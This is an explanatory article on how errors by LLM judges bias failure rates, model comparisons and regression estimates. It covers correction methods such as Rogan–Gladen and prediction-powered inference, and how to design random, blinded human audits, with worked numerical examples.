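# Checking and correcting conclusions drawn from AI-graded model outputs

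## What is estimated when a model's grades stand in for human ones

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the grading in research on language models. A researcher who wants to know how often a model makes things up has to check thousands of its answers, and human graders are slow and expensive. So the researcher sends each answer to a second model with a grading instruction and gets back a label such as "contains an unsupported claim". This is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, and the grading model is the *judge*.

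Judges make mistakes, as human graders do. How much the mistakes matter depends on what the researcher wants to know, which is usually a number about the whole collection of answers, such as a failure rate, a difference between two models, or a regression coefficient (roughly, how much an outcome changes when another variable changes). The *target quantity* is the value this number would take if every item had a human label. The *naive estimate* is the same number computed from the judge's labels as if they were human ones. The two can differ greatly, and researchers can't detect the difference from the judge's labels alone.

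### One study from start to finish

*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models keep to the norms of research integrity when the wording of a request pushes against them. Its researchers collected 21,600 responses to prompts in five framings, one of them covert, and had two judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, label the responses against a rubric. GPT-5.5 returned a usable judgment for 21,492 responses and Claude for 20,621, which left 979 without a label from Claude. Leaving out those 979 has little effect on the average if they resemble the rest, but if a judge tends to fail on the most troubling responses, the average is biased even if every label it does return is correct.

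To check the judges, three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 from each framing, and the majority's decision counted as the truth. A human label used this way is a *gold label*, and the items with both a gold label and a judge label form the *audit sample*. Ideally, researchers draw that sample at random, with known probabilities. GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of the 997 responses that all three annotators could label, and Claude matched it on 91.5% of the 973 for which it gave a valid judgment. Agreement was lowest on the covert prompts, where the annotators also agreed least with one another.

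Once the outputs are labelled, researchers turn the labels into rates, compare the rates and draw a conclusion. An overall agreement of 91% doesn't show where the other 9% of labels fall. The damage they do depends on whether they are spread evenly over the models under test or concentrated on one model or framing, and many researchers never check. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a pattern common in published work, in which researchers compare the judge with a small human sample, report a high agreement score, and then run their significance tests on the raw judge labels as though the score justified doing so.

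### Two models with the same failure rate

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Models A and B each give 10,000 responses. Exactly 2,000 of each model's responses contain an unsupported claim, so both models have a true failure rate of 20% and the true difference is zero. A judge grades all 20,000 responses.

**Model A**

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
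| Sound | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

**Model B**

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Sound | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means "contains an unsupported claim". *Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that the judge marks positive, which is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 0.90, for both models. *Specificity* is the share of true negatives that the judge marks negative, which is 7,600 out of 8,000, or 0.95, for A and 7,200 out of 8,000, or 0.90, for B.

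*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0.85 for A and 0.80 for B. J is also the difference between the share of bad responses the judge flags and the share of good ones it flags. For A, that is 90% minus 5%, or 85 percentage points. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags good and bad responses equally often has a J of 0, and its flags carry no information about the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct. It has perfect sensitivity to correct responses and zero specificity, and the model under test scores 100% whatever it wrote.

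A researcher in a real study sees only the bottom row of each table. The naive estimates are 22% for A and 26% for B, so model B looks four percentage points worse, but the true rates are equal. The whole difference comes from the 400 extra sound responses that the judge flagged in B. This is *uneven error*, meaning judge error whose rate or direction depends on a variable in the analysis, here the model that wrote the response. Statisticians call it differential or systematic error. Ordinary differences between models can cause it. Arawjo notes that judges are known to favour long or confident answers and their own output, and two models seldom write in the same style.

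### Right labels, right totals, right concept

The judge in the example labels 18,400 of 20,000 responses correctly, or 92%. That may be good enough for picking out responses for a second look, but the comparison between the models is still wrong. An aggregate can also be right when many labels are wrong. If the judge had flagged only 200 of A's sound responses, those false alarms would have offset the 200 bad responses it missed, and the naive estimate would have been exactly right, at 20%, despite 400 wrong labels. The accuracy of individual labels is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the aggregate, and vice versa.

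*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reports a real case with the same overall accuracy. The researchers took 448,000 news-site comments that humans had labeled for toxicity and ran them through Perspective, a toxicity classifier from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The researchers then ran a regression to predict toxicity from a comment's number of likes, identity disclosure and the interaction of the two. Likes had a small negative effect when they used Perspective's labels, but there was no detectable relationship when they used the human labels.

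Whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure is a separate problem, which researchers call *construct validity*. A gold label is true only by convention. Lee and colleagues, for instance, define a correct response as one that humans judge correct. Suppose the annotators in the running example have no time to look anything up and mark a claim as unsupported whenever it lacks a citation. A judge that reproduces their labels perfectly then measures missing citations rather than unsupported claims. Statistical correction can't fix this, because at best it recovers the number that human labels would have given.

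The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that automating grading favours "constructs that are readily machine-scoreable" over the ones evaluators care about. It therefore wants evaluators to treat the decision to automate as an explicit design step.

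### Intervals and false findings

Ten thousand responses are a sample of what a model would write, and a different ten thousand would give a slightly different rate. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range around the estimate. *Coverage* is how often intervals computed the same way from repeated samples contain the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

A 95% confidence interval estimates where the true value lies, and the score from a fresh run of the same size falls inside the old interval only about 83% of the time. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, the Canadian AI Safety Institute defines the interval somewhat loosely, as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions.

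For model A, the textbook formula gives an interval from 21.2% to 22.8%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. If the researcher repeated the study a thousand times with new responses and the same judge, the interval would contain 20% about twice, when it should do so about 950 times. The formula accounts for random variation in which responses are sampled, but not for grading error. Collecting more responses would make the interval even less likely to contain 20%, because it would narrow around 22%.

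The *false finding rate* is how often a test reports an effect where there is none. Statisticians call such a report a Type I error, and the usual threshold is meant to hold the rate to 5%. In the example, the naive difference between B and A is 4 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 5.2. The two models are equally good, but a repeat of the study would report a difference between them practically every time.

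A false finding is an error about the models, which is different from the judge's own false positives, the 400 and 800 individual sound responses that it flagged. If the judge had flagged 400 sound responses in each set, it would have put both rates at 22%. The difference between the rates would then have been right, even though both rates were wrong.

### Where the methods come from

Epidemiologists faced this problem with screening tests long before computer scientists did. A test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of people who test positive is not the share who are sick. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published what is now called the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the test's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the true rate.

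Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier validation study, the same kind of test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate to 2.4%. A small audit can show that a rate is wrong and still leave the corrected rate imprecise. Here the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the specificity is based on only 32 people.

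Another source is the statistics of missing data. In 1994 James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao worked out how to estimate a regression when researchers observe some variables for only part of the sample. An AI-graded study with an audit has the same kind of data, with a cheap judge label on every item and a gold label on a few. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, uses the average judge error in the audit sample to correct an estimate made from judge labels.

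Social scientists encountered this problem in content analysis, where they trained classifiers to sort news articles and posts into categories. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 such studies published between 2013 and 2021. In 85% of them, the researchers reported accuracy measures such as precision or recall. In 19%, they said that mislabelled texts might introduce measurement error, and in one study they used a correction.

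General-purpose language models took over as graders from 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to score chatbots' answers to a question set called MT-Bench. A supervised classifier has to learn from human labels, so anyone who built one had labels to check its results against. A language model used as a judge needs only a prompt, so a study can now go from raw outputs to a published conclusion without any human labels.

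### How common the practice is

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four leading language-technology conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, and for the first time more papers used judges than human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, or about one in three of those that used a judge, explicitly checked the judge against people.

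These figures are themselves AI-graded, because Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers. When they audited the readings, the models' combined answer on whether a paper used a judge agreed with human readers on 95% of 110 papers. The models missed no paper that used a judge, but about 16% of the papers they marked as using one did not. If that proportion held among the 2025 papers, the true figure would be about 39%, not 46%. The overstatement may well be smaller, because the researchers later filtered out some of the papers that had caused confusion. Either way, the rise since 2023 is far too steep to be an artefact of these errors.

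Narrower fields look similar. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty quantification, the study of methods that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. In 61 of them, an automated judge decided which answers were correct. These judges included language models and older tools, such as measures of word overlap. Researchers validated the judge against human judgments in 14 of the 61 papers.

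### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment on 30 January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). A companion publication on statistics followed in February. NIST's announcement of that publication, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. NIST asks evaluators to state which quantity they mean and to compute the interval for that quantity.

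The most specific official text on judges is the one that NAAIMES, the international network, completed in July 2026. The network asks evaluators to validate judge outputs against human judgments on a representative sample and to report results with standard errors or intervals. Correction with techniques such as PPI is optional, listed with the use of several judges and agreement scores among the things evaluators "may also consider". The document does not cover how to interpret results.

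The Canadian institute comes closest to describing the problem in the running example. In ISED's post, it warns that a judge counting refusals may make systematic errors that skew the result in one direction. It recommends having human reviewers spot-check outputs and disclosing how much they checked. This would help readers distrust the comparison of A and B, but spot checks alone would not correct the 26% to 20%.

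Arawjo complains that guidance of this kind often doesn't name methods and leaves practitioners to choose their own. NIST seems to agree that the matter is unsettled, since it lists the best way to validate a language model as a judge among its open questions.

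## How grading errors distort averages, differences and regression coefficients

In the running example, both true failure rates were 20%, but the judge's grades gave 22% and 26%. Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate both measured rates in advance.

### The judged rate

Call the true rate θ and the rate computed from the judge's labels p. The judge's flags are its hits among the true positives plus its false alarms among the true negatives, so:

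p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives a shorter form, in which J is Youden's J:

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

For model A this is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.22, and for model B it is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.26.

False alarms push the judged rate up and misses push it down, so the direction of the error depends on how many true positives and true negatives there are to get wrong. The two kinds of mistake cancel at exactly one true rate:

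θ = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

Lee and colleagues work through an example in which the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, where a positive is a correct answer. The judge's errors cancel out when the true rate of correct answers is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. The judged rate is too high below that point and too low above it. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%, so the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 27.

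When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the balance point is 50%, however accurate the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations with such judges at 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy. Confidence intervals around the naive rate contained the true rate far too rarely, except when the true rate was near 50%.

The relative distortion is largest when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 responses contain an unsupported claim, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as it did for A. It flags 90 of the 100 bad responses and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so the judged failure rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. Because the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound responses, even a model with no unsupported claims would get a judged failure rate of 5%.

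### The gap between two models

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the constant term drops out of the difference:

p(B) − p(A) = J × [θ(B) − θ(A)]

The gap shrinks but keeps its sign (as long as the judge is better than chance), and a true gap of zero stays zero.

Unequal error rates can create a false difference between models or reverse their ranking. In the running example, B's lower specificity adds 5 points to its judged failure rate and its slightly lower J takes away 1, leaving the false gap of 4. B gets a higher judged failure rate than A whenever its true rate is above 15%. If B really failed 17% of the time, it would be three points better than A but look 1.6 points worse. Hiding the models' names from the judge doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because they can depend on the kind of work each model produces, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of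 LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out.

A larger sample makes the false gap look more convincing. A standard test divides the gap by its standard error to get a z score, and calls the gap statistically significant if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. The judge's errors hold the expected gap at 4 points whatever the sample size, while the standard error keeps falling:

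| Responses per model | Standard error of the gap | z for a 4-point gap | How often the test reports a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 points | 0.7 | 10% |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 1.5 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 3.0 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 6.6 | over 99.99% |

The last column shows the false finding rate, which should be 5% in every row. With 500 responses each, a researcher who got the expected gap would call the result inconclusive. With 10,000 each, the same gap would have a p-value below one in ten billion.

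The same thing happens with real data. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a small language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. Employers had also ticked a box for remote jobs, which gave a benchmark estimate. In samples of 10,000 postings, the usual 95% interval contained the benchmark estimate less than 10% of the time, and in 200 samples as large as the full data set it never did.

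Rankings built from head-to-head comparisons have this problem too. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) used simulations to test a standard ranking model that treats all judges as equally reliable. The model's coverage was below 95% and fell further as the number of comparisons rose.

### When the judge's label is the outcome

A comparison of two models is a simple regression. Let X be 0 for a response from A and 1 for a response from B, and let Y be the gold label, with 1 for an unsupported claim. The slope of Y on X is then B's failure rate minus A's. With one predictor, the least-squares slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X.

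The judge's label is the gold label plus an error, which is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The covariance of X with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the naive slope is:

naive slope = true slope + Cov(X, error) / Var(X)

For A, 400 false alarms and 200 misses make the average error +0.02. For B, 800 false alarms and 200 misses make it +0.06. Half of the responses come from each model, so Var(X) is 0.25 and Cov(X, error) is 0.01. The slope therefore shifts by 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, which is the same false gap of four points. This formula works for any X, such as the length of the prompt or a model's release date.

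The slope can be biased even when the judge's errors average zero. If the errors averaged −0.02 for A and +0.02 for B, the overall failure rate would be right, but the slope would still shift by 0.04. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models that stand in for survey respondents. If a model slightly overstates the donations of one political group and slightly understates those of another, the estimated effect of politics on giving is wrong even if the average donation is right. The paper also cites a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which labels with 90% accuracy biased a coefficient by roughly 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

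Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) give the result for several predictors in *Large Language Models*. The bias in each coefficient equals the matching coefficient from a regression of the judge's error on the same predictors. Control variables can therefore help if they explain the errors. For example, if the judge raises more false alarms for B only because B writes longer responses, adding length to the regression could remove the bias. The coefficient would then compare the models at equal length rather than overall.

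Knowing that every label is within some small distance of the human one limits the bias, but the errors can still correlate with a predictor and shift its coefficient. Ludwig and colleagues prove that labels are safe to use in every regression a researcher might run only if they match the human labels everywhere.

Errors in yes-or-no labels change a regression slope even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every response. In that case, the slope is multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so with a J of 0.85, a true difference of 10 points becomes 8.5. This happens because the judge can only grade a true 0 too high or a true 1 too low, which makes the error depend on the true label. Textbooks often say that random noise in an outcome leaves the slope unchanged and only widens its interval, but that applies to measurements such as weight, where the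 noise can be unrelated to the true value.

### When the judge's label is the predictor

Sometimes the judge's label is the explanatory variable rather than the outcome. For example, a researcher might use the judge's flags to estimate how much less satisfied users are with responses that contain an unsupported claim. If the judge makes errors in both directions, the flagged and unflagged groups each contain some responses that belong in the other. This mixing brings the groups' average satisfaction closer together, a distortion called *attenuation*.

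If the errors have nothing to do with satisfaction, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by:

1 − (share of flagged items that are sound) − (share of unflagged items that are bad)

Farahat credits this result to the economist Dennis Aigner, who published it in 1973. For model A, 400 of the 2,200 flagged responses are sound (18.2%) and 200 of the 7,800 unflagged ones are bad (2.6%), so the factor is about 0.79. If unsupported claims really lower satisfaction by 10 points, the regression gives a drop of about 7.9.

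Unlike J, this factor depends heavily on how common the positives are. For the model with a 1% failure rate, the judge flags 585 responses, and 495 of those are sound. The factor falls to 0.15, so a 10-point drop in satisfaction looks like a 1.5-point drop, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

Constant and random errors in scores on a scale affect regression slopes differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) simulates a study that predicts students' performance from how specific their goals are, scored from 0 to 2. With perfect scores, the estimated slope is 0.49. Adding one point to every score leaves the slope at 0.49, because the differences between students stay the same. Adding random noise to the scores reduces it to 0.29.

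### Is error only conservative?

In a least-squares regression with a single predictor, labelling errors that are unrelated to anything else in the analysis can only hide effects through attenuation, so any effect that survives them must be real. Actual studies often break one of these conditions, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues call it a widespread misconception that labelling errors can only hide effects in general.

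When a regression has a second predictor, errors in one variable can create a false effect for the other. Suppose that 10% of short responses and 30% of long ones contain an unsupported claim, that each such claim lowers user satisfaction by 10 points, and that length itself has no effect. The judge makes errors at the same rates as it did for A, for both short and long responses. A researcher who controls for the judge's flags will still find lower satisfaction with long responses. Among flagged responses, about 67% of the short ones actually contain an unsupported claim, compared with 89% of the long ones, so the long ones score about 2.2 points lower. The flags capture only part of the difference in quality, and the regression attributes the rest to length.

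Grading errors can also create a false interaction in logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes. The model works with odds, the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. For example, a vague prompt might double the odds of failure on both easy and hard tasks, taking the failure rate from 1% to 2% on the easy ones and from 20% to 33% on the hard ones. If the same judge labels everything, its false alarms outnumber the real failures on easy tasks, so the odds there appear to rise by a factor of only 1.15, compared with 1.77 on hard tasks. The researcher would wrongly report that vague prompts do more harm on hard tasks.

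Uneven grading error can bias an estimate in either direction. In one simulation by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, a classifier with 74% accuracy measured one of the predictors, and its mistakes were modestly correlated with the part of the outcome that the predictors didn't explain. The uncorrected slope had the opposite sign to the true slope.

In Farahat's job postings, remote jobs paid about 16% more than comparable on-site jobs when employers' own field identified the remote jobs, but only about 9% more when a language model labelled them. Farahat also audited postings by hand and found errors in the employers' field, but correcting for them gave a similar figure of about 15%. The model was rarely wrong when it labelled a job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that announced remote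 work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs.

Farahat then kept the number of misses the same but picked the missed jobs at random, and the estimate rose to about 14%. So about two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from the number of misses. In the tenth of the data where remote work was most common, remote jobs paid about 5% more, but the model's labels made them appear to pay about 3.5% less.

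In the toxicity study, the labels from the classifier Perspective created the spurious effect of likes and also hid a real effect. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict whether a comment disclosed the writer's identity from its likes, its toxicity as labeled by Perspective, and the interaction of the two. Toxicity appeared to explain the link between likes and disclosure, so a researcher would have rejected a direct relationship that the human labels support. The correlation between Perspective's mistakes and identity disclosure was only 0.12, which few people would worry about in a validation table. A correction called maximum likelihood adjustment fixed both regressions using 10,000 human labels.

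Even error that shrinks effects isn't always conservative. If a developer wants to show that a safety measure does *not* make a model less useful, shrinkage favors the developer's claim. With a judge whose J is 0.6, a real loss of 5 points appears as 3, which is easier to dismiss as noise. TeBlunthuis and colleagues add that when researchers publish only their significant results, noisy labels can inflate the published effects, because only the overestimates reach significance.

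### When the more accurate annotator does more damage

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, ask whether a researcher can rely on the more accurate of two annotators. They simulated 10,000 patients, about half of them on a new antibiotic and the rest on an older one. Three simulated AI annotators read the patients' notes and recorded who had an adverse reaction. The true coefficient for the new drug in a logistic regression was 1.0.

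| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Annotator 2 makes the new drug look much safer than it is, and annotator 3 makes it look more dangerous. Annotator 1 makes more than twice as many mistakes as either of them, but its estimate is closer to the truth. The gap between annotators 1 and 3 is small (0.38 against 0.43). Yang and Wang chose the error patterns to produce this result, so the simulation shows that a more accurate annotator can give a worse estimate, but not how often this happens.

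To see whether this happens in practice, they re-analysed two published studies, replacing the original human coders with eight open-weight language models. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained raters had scored the children's essays. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also showed a significant benefit, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The largest of these came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, while the model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave a fairly small estimate.

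Random scoring error may explain part of that shortfall. If the effect is measured in standard deviations, as such effects usually are, random error alone would reduce 0.44 to about 0.32 for a model with a correlation of 0.73. It wouldn't explain why the model with the lower correlation came closer to the human result. Every model's scores showed that the programme worked, so anyone who only wanted to know whether it worked would have got the right answer from any of them.

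The models reproduced the second study's result less reliably. That study had found that Russian state television linked the country's officials to good economic news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Some of the eight models reproduced this, but two, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave the opposite result, with officials more likely to appear as the cause of bad news. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, whose estimates had opposite signs, disagreed on half of the news items.

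Disagreement on that scale suggests that the models understood the question differently, and the crowd workers who produced the original labels may not have agreed on its meaning either. A researcher who had used only Gemma-3-27B would have had no sign that anything was wrong. None of the eight models is among the strongest available today, and a better judge might well come closer to the human coders. But a much larger replication of annotation studies, by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, also found that the choice of model or prompt can flip a conclusion.

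## Designing the human audit

To learn how often a judge is wrong, and on which model's responses, people have to label some of the responses it graded. How they choose and read those responses limits what the audit can show, and no formula can correct for a badly drawn sample.

### Write down the target and the rubric

Designing the audit starts with choosing the target quantity, because it determines which responses need human labels. In the running example, the target is B's failure rate minus A's, so each model needs its own audit.

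The rubric defines what counts as a positive. Fang and colleagues give a good example that scores how specific students' study goals are. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, preparing for Friday's tutorial by reading "all the materials" scores 1, and naming the five assigned articles scores 2. In a pilot, four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached an agreement above 0.85. Fang and colleagues also advise deciding beforehand how closely the judge must match people for the planned analysis, so that nobody keeps adjusting the prompt until the match looks acceptable.

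Without a written rubric, each rater applies their own standard. This shows up as disagreement concentrated on one kind of response, such as claims that are true but have no citation. A pilot on a few dozen responses usually reveals these differences while they are still easy to fix.

### Keep tuning items out of the audit

Researchers improve a judge's prompt by reading its mistakes. If those mistakes come from the audit items, the prompt becomes fitted to those items, and the audit understates the judge's error on other items. Arawjo considers it cheating even to eyeball a few disagreements and tweak the wording, and compares this to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is statistically significant.

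Just picking the grading prompt that scores best on the audit items can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose ten prompts are all 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently. On 100 audit items, the best of the ten will score about 94% on average. Testing it on fresh responses would reveal the problem, because its score would fall back to about 90%.

The remedy is to split off the tuning items at random before anyone looks at the data, or to collect them in a pilot. If the researcher revises the judge because it did badly in the audit, the revised judge needs new audit items.

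### Draw the audit at random and record the probabilities

Suppose someone labels 200 of A's 10,000 responses and finds 40 failures. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that such labels establish little by themselves. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if all the other responses pass, to 98.4%, if they all fail. Only random selection justifies treating the 200 as a guide to the rest.

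The first 200 rows of a file, or the 200 shortest responses, are not guaranteed to represent the full set. Because the judge has labelled every response, its labels can be used to partly check a sample. The judge flagged about 26% of B's responses, so a random audit of B should contain about the same share of flagged responses. A much higher or lower share means that something went wrong in the draw. Arawjo's software, evalstats, runs checks of this kind but can't catch every unrepresentative sample.

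Random selection also protects against a bad judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a correction method on simulated judges that were biased, that shared most of their errors, or that all failed on the same 8% of items. The method's statistical guarantees held in every case because they depend on the random audit. The quality of the judges affects only how many human labels the method needs.

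The researcher should draw a separate sample from each model or condition. If two models answered the same prompts, Arawjo's paired tests require human labels for both responses to each sampled prompt. It also helps to fix the sample before labelling starts and to publish the seed, the number that lets others repeat the random draw, so that nobody can swap out an awkward item unnoticed. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, did this for an audit of 150 items and chose the items without using the models' responses.

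Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the categories in the gold set. This gives a better look at rare categories, but if half of the audited responses are failures by design, the failure rate in the full set is probably different. A balanced sample therefore needs the weights described below.

### How many labels are enough?

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets a floor of 15, below which evalstats reports no corrected results. He says the floor is loosely informed by his simulations and by earlier work in which prediction-powered inference did poorly with very few labels.

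These are minimums for running a correction, and they don't guarantee a precise answer or even that the audit will reveal an uneven error. With 30 random responses from each model in the running example, the audit would contain on average 1.2 false alarms for A and 2.4 for B. In 29% of audits, A's sample would contain none. Detecting the difference between the two false-alarm rates four times out of five would take roughly 540 labels per model.

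A careful audit is also useless if nobody uses it to correct the analysis. Arawjo shows this with 860 real student essays on four topics, scored by a panel of six models. The audit compared the panel's scores with two trained raters' scores for 30 random essays per topic, and they agreed well. The panel's raw scores still showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). When Arawjo used the audit to correct the test, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

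### Hide the judge's label and the model's name

Raters who see the judge's answer give answers closer to it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations, some of them with a language model's suggested labels on screen. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. Using the labels made with suggestions to grade models raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

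Suppose the raters in the running example defer to the judge in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The audit would then move B's rate from 26% to 23% instead of 20%, and A's from 22% to 21%, leaving a false gap of two points after the correction. The researcher would notice only unusually good agreement, which looks like success. For the same reason, it is risky to have people verify gold labels drafted by a strong model, an option that Fang and colleagues list as a way to save time.

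*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), which checks the materials of a cybersecurity benchmark, describes a stricter arrangement. Reviewers received the task materials, but not the existing labels or the reports from the language models that had helped produce those labels.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response either, because they may expect one of them to do worse. If the labels will be used in a regression, raters also shouldn't see any other variable in it that could sway them. Farahat found that the relationship between pay and a person's remote-work labels for job postings was about three times as steep when the person could see the salary as when it was hidden. He calls this difference suggestive rather than conclusive. But hiding a variable can also remove evidence that raters need. Deleting every sentence that mentioned pay also deleted the evidence of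 remote work in 6% to 12% of postings.

### Use at least two raters and keep their disagreements

With one rater per item, the researcher can't tell a rater's slip from a judge's mistake. Two raters working independently expose many of these slips, provided the researcher saves both original labels before anyone discusses them. In the *MisleadQA* audit, each item went to two of six annotators, and every pair shared ten items, which makes it easy to spot an annotator who disagrees with all the others.

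Someone then has to settle the disagreements. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), an audit of reference answers for turning questions into database queries, used a third reading, made with access to both experts' verdicts and reasons. This reading could also return a verdict neither expert had given.

Settling only the disagreements leaves in place every mistake that both raters made, so a researcher should also recheck a small random sample of the agreed items. Similarly, reviewers in the CyberGym audit reread 90 of the 1,400 labels on which two rounds of language-model review had agreed, and overturned two.

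### When the behaviour is rare

Many of the behaviours that safety researchers look for turn up in well under 1% of responses. Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of 10,000 responses, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 2.4% of the responses, nearly five times the true rate. Only 45 of its 244 flags (18%) are correct, a share called the judge's *precision*.

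Reading only the flagged responses saves work and gives the judge's exact precision, but it can't reveal the failures that the judge passed. If the judge had passed 500 failures instead of 5, the researcher would still read the same 244 flagged responses and find the same 45 failures. In Farahat's job postings, about 95% of the flags were correct, but reading them would not have revealed the remote jobs that the model missed.

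How much those misses matter depends on the analysis. Farahat considers a regression where the label is a predictor and only 3% of items are positive. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, misses must outnumber false alarms by about 33 to 1 to do as much damage. If the judge misses half of the positives, and the ones it misses differ from the ones it catches by half the size of the effect under study, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 is enough. An auditor has to read some of the responses that the judge passed to tell which case applies.

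A simple random audit isn't much help either, because most of the responses it samples are sound. A sample of 744 would contain about four failures, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, half the rate itself.

It is better to spend the same 744 labels unevenly. The researcher reads all 244 flagged responses and a random 500 of the 9,756 that the judge passed. Each response then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. That is 1 for a flagged response and 9,756/500, or about 19.5, for a passed one:

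estimated failure rate = (failures among the flags + 19.5 × failures found among the passes) / 10,000

Averaged over many draws, this formula gives the true value of 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.10 percentage points. But in about 77% of audits, the 500 passed responses will include no misses, and the estimate will be 0.45%. Most of the other audits will find one miss, which counts as 19.5 and raises the estimate to about 0.65%.

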